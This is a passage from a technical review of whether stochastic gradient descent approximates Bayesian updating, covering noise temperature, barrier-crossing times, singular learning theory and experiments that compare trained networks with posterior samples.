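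Chen and colleagues illustrate this with the loss ¼(θ² − μ)², which has two minima at ±√μ and a peak between them at zero. With weak noise, SGD spends most of its time near the minima. When the noise is strong enough that ζ² exceeds 2μ, its stationary distribution is concentrated entirely at the peak, where the loss is higher by μ²/4. No equilibrium distribution with a positive temperature favors the peak over the minima, and further training moves the parameters closer to this worse solution.

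The same calculation applies to the two-layer linear network that Saxe and colleagues solved without noise. If a pattern has strength s in the data, the logarithm of its strength in the network initially grows at a rate of 2s − ηζ². SGD never learns patterns weaker than ηζ²/2, however many examples it sees. With η = 0.01 and ζ = 1, the threshold is 0.005. Learning a pattern of that strength would lower a squared-error loss by 0.0000125. This threshold is a true noise floor, unlike the one around a minimum, where the effects of a weak slope can still add up. It depends on the noise growing with the weights as the model assumes.

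Lowering the learning rate lets SGD learn some of these patterns, but the time already spent at the higher rate still matters. A pattern with s = 0.003 shrinks at η = 0.01 and grows at η = 0.001, and each step at the higher rate takes about eight steps at the lower one to undo. A long early phase at the higher rate can therefore build up a bias against a weak pattern, whereas exact Bayesian updating would count the evidence in its favour from the start.

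Chen and colleagues also found signs of collapse in two standard image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-18. After training, some layers contained large clusters of neurons with nearly identical incoming and outgoing weights. Higher learning rates usually left fewer independent neurons. Staying longer at a high rate before lowering it had the same effect and also improved test accuracy. Changes in batch size had complicated effects, which the simple theory does not predict.

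### Heavy tails and separate steps

The temperature formula uses only the variance of the gradient noise, so it would fail if the noise were heavy-tailed, with extreme values so common that its variance is infinite. SGD could then jump over a barrier in a single step, and the barrier's width would matter more than its height.

Umut Simsekli and colleagues reported evidence for heavy-tailed noise in 2019. According to Xie and colleagues, Simsekli's team pooled the gradients of all parameters and treated them as draws from one distribution. Because some parameters have much noisier gradients than others, the pool can look heavy-tailed even if the noise in each parameter is Gaussian. Xie and colleagues compared whole gradients across batches and found the noise close to Gaussian when a batch contained more than 16 examples. Their objection to the original measurement is convincing, at least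 for image classifiers. Language models may differ, since the measured variance for BERT, an early language model, had still not settled after ten million samples.

Other work finds heavy tails in the parameters themselves. The probability that SGD is at a distance z from the origin can fall only as a power of z. Azizian and colleagues point out that these results concern very large distances and don't show which minimum SGD will be near.

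Most of the theory also models SGD's discrete steps as a continuous process. This often works well for ordinary training. In image classifiers, replacing real gradient noise with Gaussian noise of the same covariance leaves the training and test curves almost unchanged. *Is Stochastic Gradient Descent Effective?* (2025) reviews the known limits of the continuous model, including possible errors when η/B is large.

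The approximation is less reliable for rare events such as barrier crossings, which depend on the extremes of the noise. If every training example pushes the parameters downhill along part of a barrier, every batch does too, and SGD can't cross that part if it is longer than a single step. A Gaussian model with the same variance would still predict a crossing eventually. The approximation also has to hold for long enough to reach equilibrium. As the learning rate falls, the continuous process tracks SGD more closely over any fixed training period, but the time needed to reach equilibrium grows exponentially. Azizian and colleagues conclude that the approximation can't establish the long-run distribution of SGD.

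### A modified energy

Azizian and colleagues therefore analyse the separate steps directly, using large-deviations theory, the mathematics of very unlikely events. They assign a cost to each route between two minima according to how improbable the necessary noise is. Moving downhill costs nothing. The energy E of a minimum is the lowest total cost of a network of routes that leads to it from all the others. In the long run, and for small learning rates, the probability of finding SGD near that minimum is roughly proportional to

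e^(−E/η).

If the noise is Gaussian and equal everywhere, E is the loss times 2/σ², which recovers the earlier temperature formula with σ² as the variance of the batch gradient. Under other kinds of noise, SGD favors minima in a different order. Azizian and colleagues consider noise that grows in proportion to the loss, as earlier experiments had found in deep networks. The depth of a minimum then matters only through its logarithm, and flatness matters more, so the minimum that SGD visits most need not have the lowest loss.

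This theorem is the most general support for an equilibrium law like the one in the Bayesian comparison, but it doesn't cover the case of a tiny loss difference δ against a large volume ratio R. It determines the exponent only up to a small error, which dividing by η then magnifies. A fixed R changes the log-odds by ln(R), while the energies contribute terms proportional to 1/η. For small enough η, R therefore has no visible effect on the result, and a loss difference small enough to be comparable to that effect can't be distinguished from the error. The theorem also assumes that the noise never vanishes, which rules out both stochastic collapse and surfaces where SGD stops.

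### The time needed to cross a barrier

An equilibrium matters only if SGD can reach it. *The global convergence time of stochastic gradient descent in non-convex landscapes* (Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues, 2025) shows that the average number of steps to reach the lowest minimum grows as e^(E/η), where E now measures the hardest escape SGD may have to make on the way. That escape can be from a trap off the direct route.

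The test used a function of two variables with three valleys. SGD started in the middle valley, with the lowest minimum on one side and a trap on the other. Over 500 runs at each learning rate η, the logarithm of the average time to reach the lowest minimum rose linearly with 1/η, and the slope was close to the one calculated from the trap. Many runs reached the lowest minimum without falling into the trap, but those that fell in took so long that they dominated the average.

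These exponential times put two requirements in conflict. To overturn a volume ratio R in equilibrium, SGD needs a temperature of at most δ/ln(R). If the noise is equal in all directions, crossing a barrier of height ΔL takes about e^(ΔL/T) steps, apart from less important factors. At that temperature, one crossing takes at least

R^(ΔL/δ) steps.

With R = 10^6, δ = 10^-6 and a barrier of only 10^-3 nats, SGD needs 10^6000 steps, compared with about fourteen million examples for exact updating.

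A higher temperature makes crossings possible but weakens the preference for A. If SGD is to cross within N steps, T has to be at least about ΔL/ln(N), and the loss difference can then multiply the odds by no more than

N^(δ/ΔL).

This factor is 1.014 for a million steps and the same δ and ΔL. A's advantage would have to be about as large as the barrier to overturn an R of a million in a million steps. Lowering the learning rate during training doesn't avoid the limit, because runs stop moving between the valleys once crossings take longer than the remaining training.

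Even within one valley, sampling from the posterior is slow. Mandt and colleagues argue that no method based only on noisy gradients can produce more than one independent posterior sample per pass through the data. If one could, averaging its samples would locate the minimum more efficiently than averaging the parameters SGD visits, but averaging those parameters is already as efficient as such methods can be. This limit may not apply to methods that also use knowledge about where the noise comes from.

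Developers often train large language models for only about one pass over the data, which under the bound yields at most about one independent sample. That might be enough if the network is meant to be a single draw from the posterior. But the bound describes the best case inside a single valley, under assumptions that Mandt and colleagues say often fail early in training. One pass leaves no time for repeated moves between valleys.

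### Choosing a valley early

If crossings are too rare, the choice between A and B depends on where SGD goes when their paths first divide. A simple model of this moment is a ridge with valley A on one side and B on the other. Let z be the distance from the ridge, positive towards A. Let κ be the size of the ridge's downward curvature and g an extra slope towards A. Each step of SGD is then

z ← z + η(κz + g) + noise.

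The first two terms carry z away from the ridge faster and faster. Solving the equation shows that the run ends on A's side if

z₀ + g/κ + ε > 0,

where z₀ is the starting position and ε is the accumulated noise, with a standard deviation of √(T/κ). The ridge multiplies early influences more than late ones, so nearly all of ε comes from the first few multiples of 1/(ηκ) steps. This is the reverse of a valley, where the latest steps matter most.

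With the earlier values of η = 0.01, B = 50, σ = 1 and g = 10⁻³, and a start at z₀ = 0, the result depends on κ. If κ = 1, which valley SGD enters depends mostly on about the first 5,000 examples, and SGD ends on A's side 54% of the time. If κ = 0.005, it depends mostly on about the first million examples, and SGD ends on A's side 92% of the time. Further training moves the parameters deeper into the valley they have already entered.

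Only the slope near the ridge matters in this calculation, not the final loss difference δ, and that slope may point towards B even if A is better in the end. Runs that start far from the ridge stay on the side where they start, so if B's side covers far more of the starting distribution, most runs will end there. This favors B for the volume of starting points that lead to it, not for the volume of good solutions around it. Exact updating doesn't commit early in this way, because later examples can still reverse the odds.

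How often this happens in large networks depends on how many real barriers they have. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which simple paths of low loss connect separately trained solutions. If such a path slopes steadily from B to A, the effect of even a weak gradient can accumulate along it. If the path is flat, SGD may not follow it, because the noise along it is also close to zero. Xie and colleagues argue that SGD hardly moves in such directions.

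## Parameter volume against loss in flat regions of the landscape

SGD can stall along flat directions, but these directions also increase a solution's volume, which raises its posterior probability under Bayes' rule. Singular learning theory, developed by Sumio Watanabe with students and collaborators, calculates how much that volume affects the posterior as data accumulate. Its main results are theorems about Bayesian updating, and *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) treats it as an open question whether they also predict which solutions gradient descent finds.

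### Why many parameter settings compute one function

Many changes to a network's parameters leave its outputs unchanged. A common type of neuron, the ReLU, passes on its input if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. Doubling every weight into such a neuron and halving every weight out of it has no effect on the network's outputs. This rescaling is possible in every ReLU network, whatever it has learned, so it does little to favour one solution over another.

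Other freedoms depend on the solution. If all the weights out of a neuron are zero, the weights into it can take any value without changing the network's output. A solution that needs only 50 of a layer's 100 neurons can leave the weights into the other 50 free, while a solution that needs all 100 can't.

Sets of equivalent parameters can also have crossings. For example, a network with two weights, a and b, might multiply its input by ab. If the correct multiplier is 1, the solutions form the smooth curve ab = 1, but if it is 0, they form two lines, a = 0 and b = 0, which cross at the origin. There, changing either weight alone doesn't affect the output, but changing both does. Mathematicians call such points singularities. Much of classical statistics assumes that the posterior narrows to a bell curve around a single best setting, an assumption that fails for models with so many equivalent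 settings.

### The learning coefficient

Let V(ε) be the volume of the parameters near a solution whose loss is within ε of the solution's own. As ε shrinks,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (ln 1/ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient. The multiplicity m is a whole number, and when it is 1, as in most of the examples here, the logarithm disappears. Halving ε then multiplies the volume by 2^(−λ), which leaves half of it when λ = 1 and about 3% when λ = 5. With a lower λ, a larger fraction of the volume remains as ε shrinks.

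In simple cases, λ can be found by counting the squared terms in the loss. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who works on the theory, gives an example in his interview with Filan, *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*. If a model has ten parameters and its loss near the minimum is a sum of ten squares, λ is 5. If the loss is a sum of only eight squares, two parameters are free and λ is 4. A direction along which the loss rises as x⁴ adds ¼ to λ instead of ½, because the loss stays close to its minimum over a wider range.

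Unlike curvature, λ doesn't depend on the units of the parameters. Multiplying a weight by ten inside the loss function makes the curvature in that direction a hundred times as large but doesn't change λ.

### How loss and volume trade off

The free energy F of a region of parameter space is the negative logarithm of the average likelihood over it. Watanabe proved that for large n it is approximately

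F(n) = nL + λ ln n,

where L is the lowest loss in the region. The second term measures volume. After n examples, settings whose loss is within about 1/n of the minimum still explain the data almost equally well. Their share of the region is about (1/n)^λ, and the negative logarithm of that share is λ ln n.

Suppose solution B has a λ lower by 10 than A's, while its loss is higher by 10⁻³. The log-odds of A against B are then

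0.001n − 10 ln n.

| Examples n | From the loss | From the volume | Log-odds of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | −69 | −68 |
| 10,000 | 10 | −92 | −82 |
| 100,000 | 100 | −115 | −15 |
| 117,000 | 117 | −117 | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | −138 | 862 |

B is the more probable solution until about 117,000 examples. Up to 10,000 examples, more data increase its lead because they rule out a larger share of the settings around A than around B. A volume ratio that grows as n^10 therefore replaces the fixed prior ratio R, and it reaches about 10⁵¹ at the crossover. A's advantage from its lower loss eventually outweighs this ratio because it grows exponentially. With a loss difference of 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁻³, the crossover comes at about 190 million examples.

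For SGD in equilibrium with equal noise in all directions, 1/T takes the place of n. The log-odds of A become

δ/T − Δλ · ln(1/T),

where δ is A's advantage in loss and Δλ is B's advantage in λ. With the earlier settings of η = 0.01, a batch size of 50 and σ² = 1, the effective sample size 1/T is 10,000, so the log-odds are −82 however long training continues. SGD would come to favour A only if an engineer enlarged the batch to nearly 600 or cut the learning rate about twelvefold.

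Wang and Zhu (2026), in *An Eyring-Kramers Formula for Singular Wells*, proved how volume affects the time that such a process spends in a valley. They consider two separate valleys with equal loss and a single pass between them. At low temperature, the average time to leave a valley with learning coefficient λ is proportional to

e^(ΔL/T) · T^(λ − D/2),

where ΔL is the height of the pass and D is the number of parameters, again leaving out a logarithm for the multiplicity. If the barrier is the same height from both sides, lowering λ by 10 makes the stay (1/T)^10 times as long, or 10⁴⁰ times at an effective sample size of 10,000. Volume therefore favours a solution by making it harder to leave, which matters only if training lasts long enough for some runs to leave the other one. The theorem applies to noise that is equal in all directions, and Wang and Zhu do not extend it to SGD.

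### The noise floor in terms of volume

Large models never get close to an exact minimum in training, but one argument for still applying a theory of exact minima to them relies on the noise floor. If SGD can't distinguish losses that differ by less than the floor, the argument goes, those losses are effectively equal, and volume determines which settings SGD favors once training reaches the floor.

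Part of this argument is right, because noise does make some sloping directions effectively flat. For example, if the loss along a direction is 0.001x² + x⁴, the first term is larger very close to the minimum, and the direction adds ½ to λ. But if T is well above 10⁻⁶, the parameter spends most of its time further out, where the second term is larger, and the direction behaves as if it added only ¼. The theory can therefore be useful before training reaches an exact minimum, as long as λ describes the landscape at the scale over which noise moves the parameters.

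The weak point is the size of the loss differences that volume can override. In equilibrium the floor is about λT, which is the earlier formula D·T/2 with λ in place of D/2, but volume outweighs a loss difference only if

δ < Δλ · T · ln(1/T).

Take a network with λ = 10⁶ at a temperature of 10⁻¹⁰, so that the floor is 10⁻⁴ nats.

| Difference in λ | Largest loss difference that volume can outweigh | Compared with the floor |
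|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ | about 4,300 times smaller |
| 43,000 | 10⁻⁴ | equal |
| 100,000 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.3 times larger |

If the two solutions differ in λ by more than about 4%, volume can outweigh any loss difference below the floor, as the argument requires. If their λ values differ by only 10, a loss difference of 10⁻⁶, a hundredth of the floor, favours the lower-loss solution by a factor of about e^9770. Two versions of a large network that differ in one small behaviour probably have very similar values of λ, so the noise floor alone is a poor reason to ignore small loss differences between them.

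### SGD as diffusion through a porous landscape

These calculations assume that SGD has reached equilibrium. Hennick and De Baerdemacker ask what happens when some regions are hard to reach. They begin with the distance that parameters travel late in training. In ordinary random motion it grows as the square root of the number of steps, but in trained networks they found slower growth. They compare SGD to a fluid that seeps through porous rock, with regions of low loss as the pores. The coefficient λ describes how much room the pores contain, and a second number, the spectral dimension d, describes how quickly SGD spreads through that room. After t steps, the distance travelled is proportional to

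t^(d/(2λ)).

For a language model with about a million parameters, the estimates were 32 for λ and 21 for d, which give an exponent of about one third. A thousand times as many steps would move the parameters about 10 times as far, compared with 32 times in ordinary random motion. For the image classifier ResNet-18, the exponent was 0.004, so a thousand times as many steps would add about 3% to the distance. These measurements cover 1,000 to 2,000 steps at a very low learning rate, on networks that were already trained. They are good evidence that movement is slow at that stage, but they don't establish that SGD settles into an equilibrium.

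If it does, Hennick and De Baerdemacker show that the distribution within a region is proportional to e^(−L/T), with a temperature of

T = ξ^(2 − 2λ/d)

in units where the learning rate is one. Here ξ is the length scale over which they average out small irregularities in the landscape. The result is a tempered posterior whose temperature depends on how freely SGD can move through the region. To recover the exact posterior for n examples, one has to raise SGD's distribution to the power nT. Since n doesn't appear in the formula for T, the theory supports the claim that SGD weighs loss differences exponentially, but gives no reason to think that their weight keeps growing with the data.

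Hennick and De Baerdemacker tested the theory on the "two moons" problem, in which a network must separate two interlocking crescents of points. They trained 500 small networks from different random starts on the same 512 points. They approximated the Bayesian posterior with Welling and Teh's sampler, sorted all the solutions into clusters, and compared how often each method ended in each cluster. SGD favoured one cluster more strongly than the posterior did. After they corrected for the predicted temperature, the two distributions almost coincided, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.009 nats.

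The small number makes this agreement look like stronger evidence than it is. The researchers chose the scale ξ = 0.5 by checking which value made the theory fit the distribution of SGD's solutions. They also started the sampler from the best of those solutions, so it was unlikely to find regions that SGD had missed. Each network trained for only about 800 steps, which is a short time to reach equilibrium. The derivation also requires λ to be roughly constant within a region, so it doesn't determine how SGD divides its probability between two regions with different λ, which is what matters when weighing volume against loss.

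The conference abstract also limits the theory's result to "vanilla SGD" and to a steady state "(if it exists)". Adam can have several spectral dimensions during training. In tests on handwritten digits, λ correlated strongly with the distance parameters travelled under SGD but not under Adam.

### Flat regions where SGD stops

SGD can fail to reach the solution with the most volume even when no barrier blocks the way, as a small model illustrates. Suppose the data follow y = Q·x plus random noise, with a true Q of zero, and the model computes Q from two parameters, u and v. The loss gradient on each example is proportional to the gradient of Q, so wherever the gradient of Q is zero, the slope of the loss and the noise in SGD's updates are both zero.

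First let

Q = (u² + v²) · u.

Every point on the line u = 0 has the lowest possible loss. λ is lower at the origin (1/3) than on the rest of the line (1/2), so the posterior concentrates around the origin as data accumulate. SGD also moves towards the origin, because noise across the line causes the same kind of drift as label noise. In simulations, SGD moves steadily towards the origin but slows as it approaches, because the slope and the noise both shrink.

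Now replace the last factor with u²:

Q = (u² + v²) · u².

The gradient of Q is now zero all along the line. The posterior still gathers around the origin, though more slowly, with a density along the line proportional to 1/|v|. SGD stops near where it meets the line. In simulations with a batch size of 20 and a learning rate of 0.01, a thousand runs were still spread along the line after 5,000 steps. Large networks have many more directions, and unpredictable data keep some noise in their gradients, so SGD is less likely to stop completely in practice. But the example refutes any general claim that SGD ends up where the volume is greatest.

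Noise that is equal in all directions has a different effect. Larsson analyses losses such as x⁴y², for which both x = 0 and y = 0 are lines of solutions. The line y = 0 has a λ of ½ and the line x = 0 has a λ of ¼. By a heuristic calculation, a particle on y = 0 drifts towards the crossing at a speed of 2/|x|, which grows without limit as it gets closer. It then moves onto x = 0 and stays on that line, though it keeps moving along it. SGD would also tend to move towards the line with lower λ, but its gradient noise disappears there. Larsson notes that the method doesn't immediately extend to noise that follows the curvature of the loss.

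### A Bayesian switch that SGD did not make

In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) compared the two kinds of learning in a network small enough for them to calculate λ exactly. The network receives six numbers, only one of which is above zero at a time, compresses them into two, and outputs an estimate of the original six. It represents each input as an arrow in a plane. In some solutions, the tips of the arrows form a regular polygon. A pentagon represents only five of the inputs, while a hexagon represents all six.

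| Solution | λ | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 7 | 0.0687 |
| Hexagon | 8.5 | 0.0482 |

The pentagon has more volume than the hexagon but higher loss. Watanabe's formula predicts that the posterior switches from the pentagon to the hexagon at about 600 examples. When Chen and colleagues sampled from the posterior, the switch occurred between 600 and 700. This is good evidence that the formula can work in a real but tiny network with a modest number of examples.

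SGD passed through many of the same kinds of solution. When Chen and colleagues trained networks on 1,000 examples, the loss dropped suddenly between long plateaus, and the estimated λ generally rose from one plateau to the next. But they never saw a run move from the pentagon to the hexagon, even though the posterior favours the hexagon at that sample size.

The effective temperature probably doesn't explain this. With their learning rate of 0.005 and batch size of 20, the formula gives an effective sample size of 8,000/σ². That is above 600 unless the per-example gradient variance σ² exceeds about 13, which is implausible for losses this small. A more likely explanation is a barrier or a long distance between the two solutions. Chen and colleagues give both as reasons SGD might not follow the posterior, and add that the move may occur with a low probability per step.

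They do propose a link in the other direction, the "Bayesian antecedent hypothesis", which holds that whenever SGD moves from one kind of solution to another, the posterior makes the same switch at some sample size. Most of the moves they observed were consistent with this, and the analysis was inconclusive for two. The hypothesis would let researchers use Bayesian theory to list the moves SGD might make, but not to predict which ones it will make or when. Murfet, one of the paper's authors, told Filan that the step from Bayesian learning to SGD has no rigorous theoretical justification so far.

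*Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) gives a mathematical reason why training can fail to match the Bayesian posterior. The result depends on the order in which training time goes to infinity and noise goes to zero. The process can cross every barrier and reach the posterior if the time limit is taken first, but it stays in whichever valley it enters if the noise limit is taken first. The paper's networks, trained with Adam, did agree with the Bayesian theory, but only after the researchers removed the runs that got stuck in worse solutions.

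### Grokking as a move between basins

In grokking, a network fits its training examples early, performs badly on new ones for a long time, and then abruptly improves on them. According to *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, the network first enters a basin where it has memorised the examples and later moves to one where it has found the general rule. Both basins have almost no training loss, but the second has a lower learning coefficient λ and so more volume.

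The dataset stays the same throughout training, so the posterior doesn't change. The theory may explain why the general solution has more posterior probability, but the delay depends entirely on how SGD moves. Since the loss difference is close to zero, grokking provides little evidence about how heavily SGD weights loss.

The networks in the experiment had 1,024 hidden neurons and were trained to add numbers modulo 53, which means giving the remainder after dividing the sum by 53. Across 100 random seeds, the estimated λ rose to a peak and then fell. Accuracy on new examples improved as λ fell, while training accuracy hardly changed. Later in training, the total curvature of the loss began to rise while λ kept falling, so the two are not interchangeable measures of flatness.

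The measurements fit a move towards greater volume, but the theoretical formulas don't establish it. At these settings, they put λ at no more than 27,136 for the memorising solution and at 80,896 for the general one, whereas the general solution should have the lower λ if it occupies more volume. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first treats one layer of weights as frozen. The second would also be lower if the trained network used fewer distinct neurons, which the paper allows is possible. Weight decay may also contribute to the late simplification. The paper acknowledges that a complete theory connecting the posterior to SGD is still missing.

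### Limits of the large-sample formula

Even for exact Bayesian updating, λ ln n can be a poor guide in a large network. Watanabe's theorem describes a fixed network as n grows without limit, so terms that don't grow with n eventually become negligible. A network with a billion parameters may never be trained on enough examples for that to happen. In the earlier example, a 1% difference in curvature contributed about five million nats without changing λ. A difference of 10 in λ contributes only 276 nats after 10¹² examples, and it would take about e^500,000 examples to contribute five million.

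The theorem also depends on directions being exactly flat in the limit of infinite data. In the earlier example, a coefficient of 0.001 on x² raised that direction's contribution to λ from ¼ to ½ once the scale became fine enough. Real networks probably have many nearly flat directions. If the curvatures range gradually from large to tiny, more directions count as curved as n grows, and no single λ describes how the volume shrinks over a realistic range of n.

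Factoring a large weight matrix into two thinner ones shows the difficulty. The theory gives a simple λ if the matrix contains a few strong patterns and all others have strength exactly zero. In trained networks, the strengths often decline gradually, roughly as a power of their rank, so there is no clear point after which to treat them as zero. For simple linear networks, one can calculate the volume directly from all the strengths, and the result can differ greatly from what the large-sample formula gives.

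Volume still competes with loss despite these problems, which affect only the formula for volume. Free energy is well defined at any sample size or temperature, and researchers can estimate the local volume by sampling. The usual estimator runs a sampler around a trained network at a temperature of ln(n)/n, measures the average rise in loss, and divides it by that temperature to estimate λ. For a million examples, this temperature is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵. If SGD runs at 10⁻¹⁰, many directions that are steep at SGD's temperature are effectively flat at the sampler's, and the estimate of λ may be far too low to predict what SGD will do.

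## Experiments that compare trained networks with Bayesian samples

Researchers can avoid formulas for volume and temperature by counting. They train the same network many times, draw many samples from its posterior, and compare how often each method produces each solution.

### Counting the functions of a very small network

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, first studied a network with seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 neurons and one yes-or-no output. The inputs have 128 combinations, so a function is a list of 128 answers, and there are 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) such lists. They drew random parameters up to 10^10 times and counted how often each function came up. A simple power law fitted the counts. If that law also holds for functions too rare to observe, the most common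 function is about 10^39 times as probable as the rarest. The common functions were all simple, meaning that a compression algorithm can shorten their lists of answers.

They then trained the network on 118 of the 128 combinations, with labels from one fixed function. Each training set leaves the other ten labels undetermined, so 1,024 functions fit it perfectly. For each function, they compared its posterior probability with how often training found it, averaging both over a sample of training sets. The two agreed closely, with some scatter.

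Plain SGD did not reach zero training error on this task, so the comparison used Adam and a variant of SGD that draws recently misclassified examples more often. The agreement also depended on the prior. It was close when the scale of the random weights was 10 and much worse when it was 1. A match that appears only under some priors is weaker evidence than a match under the distribution from which training starts.

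### A million trained networks

Mingard and colleagues applied the same idea to larger networks. In their main experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons learned to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, using 10,000 training images. They defined a function by its labels for 100 other images, which gives about 1.3 × 10^30 possible functions, all compatible with a perfect fit to the training images. They trained the network a million times at a learning rate of 0.01 and a batch size of 32. Each run stopped after the first epoch (pass through the data) with no training errors.

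Drawing random networks until one fits 10,000 labels would take far too long, so Mingard and colleagues approximated the posterior with a Gaussian process. As a network's layers get wider, its outputs at random initialisation on any fixed set of images approach a joint Gaussian distribution whose covariances depend only on the architecture and the initialisation distribution. If the loss is squared error, conditioning this distribution on the training labels is a standard calculation, and sampling from the result takes little compute. The researchers drew a million samples.

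The SGD networks misclassified 1.88% of the test images on average, and the posterior samples 1.61%. Both methods found 913 of the same functions, which accounted for 97.7% of the training runs and 99.96% of the posterior samples. A few tens of functions made up 90% of the total under either method. A common function's frequencies under the two methods usually agreed to within a factor of ten, which is close given that the average function has a probability of 10^-30.

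The researchers found similar correlations for images of clothing, film reviews and radar data, and for Adam and three other optimisers. Some of these tests are much weaker than the first. For one convolutional network, a single function made up more than 99% of both the SGD results and the posterior samples, which leaves little to compare. For a recurrent network trained on film reviews, the functions found by both methods made up 77% of the training runs and 54% of the posterior samples, and there were only 2,200 runs.

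Cross-entropy, the negative log-probability loss that most classifiers use, has no exact posterior under a Gaussian process. Mingard and colleagues used a further approximation that underestimates probabilities, then compensated by rescaling the results by a factor of 3.6 for the digit network and 115,000 for the film reviews. The cross-entropy results can therefore show that functions common under one method are also common under the other, but they provide little evidence about whether the probabilities are equal.

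### Where the agreement weakens

The match depends on large differences in volume. When Mingard and colleagues replaced 20% of the training labels with random ones, the trained networks averaged 13.4% test error, compared with 5.8% for the posterior samples. Functions found by both methods still made up 99.3% of the posterior samples but only 24.3% of the trained networks, so most training runs ended at functions that never appeared in the posterior sample. The researchers attribute this to the random labels, which they say make the volumes of the functions that fit the training data more nearly equal, so that other influences on training matter more.

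A small training set has a similar effect. With 1,000 digit images, the functions in the posterior sample covered only about 40% of the runs with the Adagrad optimiser. The correlation tightened as the training set grew.

Pakman and colleagues reached a compatible conclusion in 2026 with a different method. They studied binary networks, whose weights can take only two values, and estimated the volume of each combination of training and test accuracy, meaning the number of weight settings that produce it. Their algorithm searches for rare combinations, so it can estimate volumes too small for plain random sampling to find. They wanted to explain why earlier experiments conflicted. In one set, randomly drawn networks that fitted the training data generalised poorly, while density estimates in another set supported the importance of volume. The two sets used datasets of different sizes, and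 the advantage of gradient training shrinks as the data increase, which may explain the conflict.

The choice of optimiser and its settings also matter. With Adam and cross-entropy, the digit network's test error was 1.13% at a batch size of 32, 2.20% at 128 and 2.67% at 512. Quadrupling the learning rate at a batch size of 512 reduced the error to 2.14% and made the frequencies of the common functions nearly the same as at 128. With squared error, larger batches gave better results instead. At a batch size of 128, RMSprop had an error of 1.02%, less than half of Adam's. The posterior is the same in comparisons that share a loss function, so it can't account for these differences. Mingard and colleagues call them second-order effects, which is fair when explaining why networks generalise at all, but they are not negligible when predicting which of two similar solutions training will find.

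The researchers also compared SGD with an idealised gradient descent that has infinitely wide layers, infinitely small steps and no gradient noise. Ten million samples from the idealised version did not include functions that accounted for about a third of the SGD runs. The researchers suspected that the infinitely small steps were responsible, but did not establish the cause.

The correspondence also holds only for some initialisation distributions, as Joar Skalse, one of Mingard's co-authors, accepts. He gives the example of a network whose weights all start at exactly zero. As a prior, that distribution puts all its probability on a single network, so no data can move the posterior away from it. SGD, however, still changes the weights if the slope of the loss at that point is not zero. A milder form of the problem arises if the weights start very small and training moves them far outside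 the range that is likely under the initialisation distribution.

### Why these counts do not measure k

Under Mingard and colleagues' formal definition of the posterior, the loss difference δ between the functions they compared is zero. The results therefore don't depend on k, the weight that training gives to loss differences, so the study tests only selection by volume.

The experiments with squared error are a partial exception because their posterior uses a Gaussian likelihood, under which a network is less probable the further its outputs are from their targets. But the researchers fixed the variance of this likelihood at 0.002 to imitate a small training error. They could have estimated k by varying the variance to see which value best matched SGD, but they did not.

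Stopping each run at the first error-free epoch also removes a chance to observe weighing. Two networks can classify every training image correctly and still differ in loss because one is more confident, and further training could act on that difference. In some experiments, the researchers trained for another 64 epochs. With cross-entropy, this reduced the scatter and brought the frequencies closer to the posterior, but they did not measure how this change depended on loss.

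If the counts are accurate only to within a factor of ten, comparing them can't detect a tenfold change in the odds (2.3 nats). Under Bayes' rule, a loss difference of 10^-6 per example produces a change of that size after 2.3 million examples. The researchers also considered a function too rare to estimate reliably if it appeared fewer than ten times, so a million runs can test volume ratios only up to about 100,000. They conjecture that the same pattern holds for much rarer functions.

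Mingard and colleagues doubt that their networks reached equilibrium. They prefer to compare training to evolution, where random mutation tends to find a structure early if many genomes produce it. If SGD works this way, how often it finds a function depends on how easily a search first reaches that function, and need not involve weighing evidence.

Scherlis and Belrose propose a similarly modest role for the optimiser. In their account, the architecture makes simple functions common, and the optimiser only has to choose among low-loss parameters in a reasonably fair way. They doubt that SGD samples from the full posterior, because doing so would take unrealistically long and because SGD's distribution differs from the posterior on small scales.

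### Sampling the posterior of an image classifier

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) sampled the posterior of an ordinary finite network, rather than the infinitely wide kind that a Gaussian process describes. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which treats the parameters as a particle sliding over the loss surface. It gives the particle a random push, follows its motion for a long time using gradients over the entire dataset, and then accepts or rejects its final position using a rule that corrects for numerical errors. If run long enough, the method produces samples from the exact posterior.

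Sampling for the main network, a 20-layer image classifier called ResNet-20, took as much computation as more than 60 million epochs of SGD. The data were 40,960 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each sample took 70,248 gradient calculations over all the images. The researchers ran three independent chains on 512 specialised processors and kept 240 samples from each chain.

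They then compared the averaged predictions of these samples with those of methods that need less computation. In the table, agreement is the share of test images on which two methods give the same most likely class. Distance is the average difference between their predicted probabilities, from 0 for identical predictions to 1 for completely different ones. The first row compares one chain with the other two.

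| Method | Accuracy | Agreement | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 |
| One SGD network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 |
| Average of 50 SGD networks | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 |
| Langevin sampler | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 |
| Best Langevin variant | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 |

The low agreement of a single SGD network is not good evidence that SGD differs from the posterior, because one exact posterior sample would also disagree with the average on some images. The average of 50 SGD networks is a fairer comparison, and it came about as close to the reference as Welling and Teh's Langevin sampler. This supports a rough correspondence between many SGD runs and many posterior samples.

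It also means that the Langevin sampler approximates the posterior imperfectly, which is another reason to be cautious about Hennick and De Baerdemacker's two-moons test.

The differences were larger on blurred or otherwise corrupted test images. The average of 50 SGD networks agreed with the reference on 79.3% of these images, while the chains agreed with each other on 86.0%. The SGD average was also more accurate than the reference, at 77.0% compared with 70.9%. SGD and the posterior therefore differ most on inputs unlike the training data, where the training loss least constrains a network's predictions.

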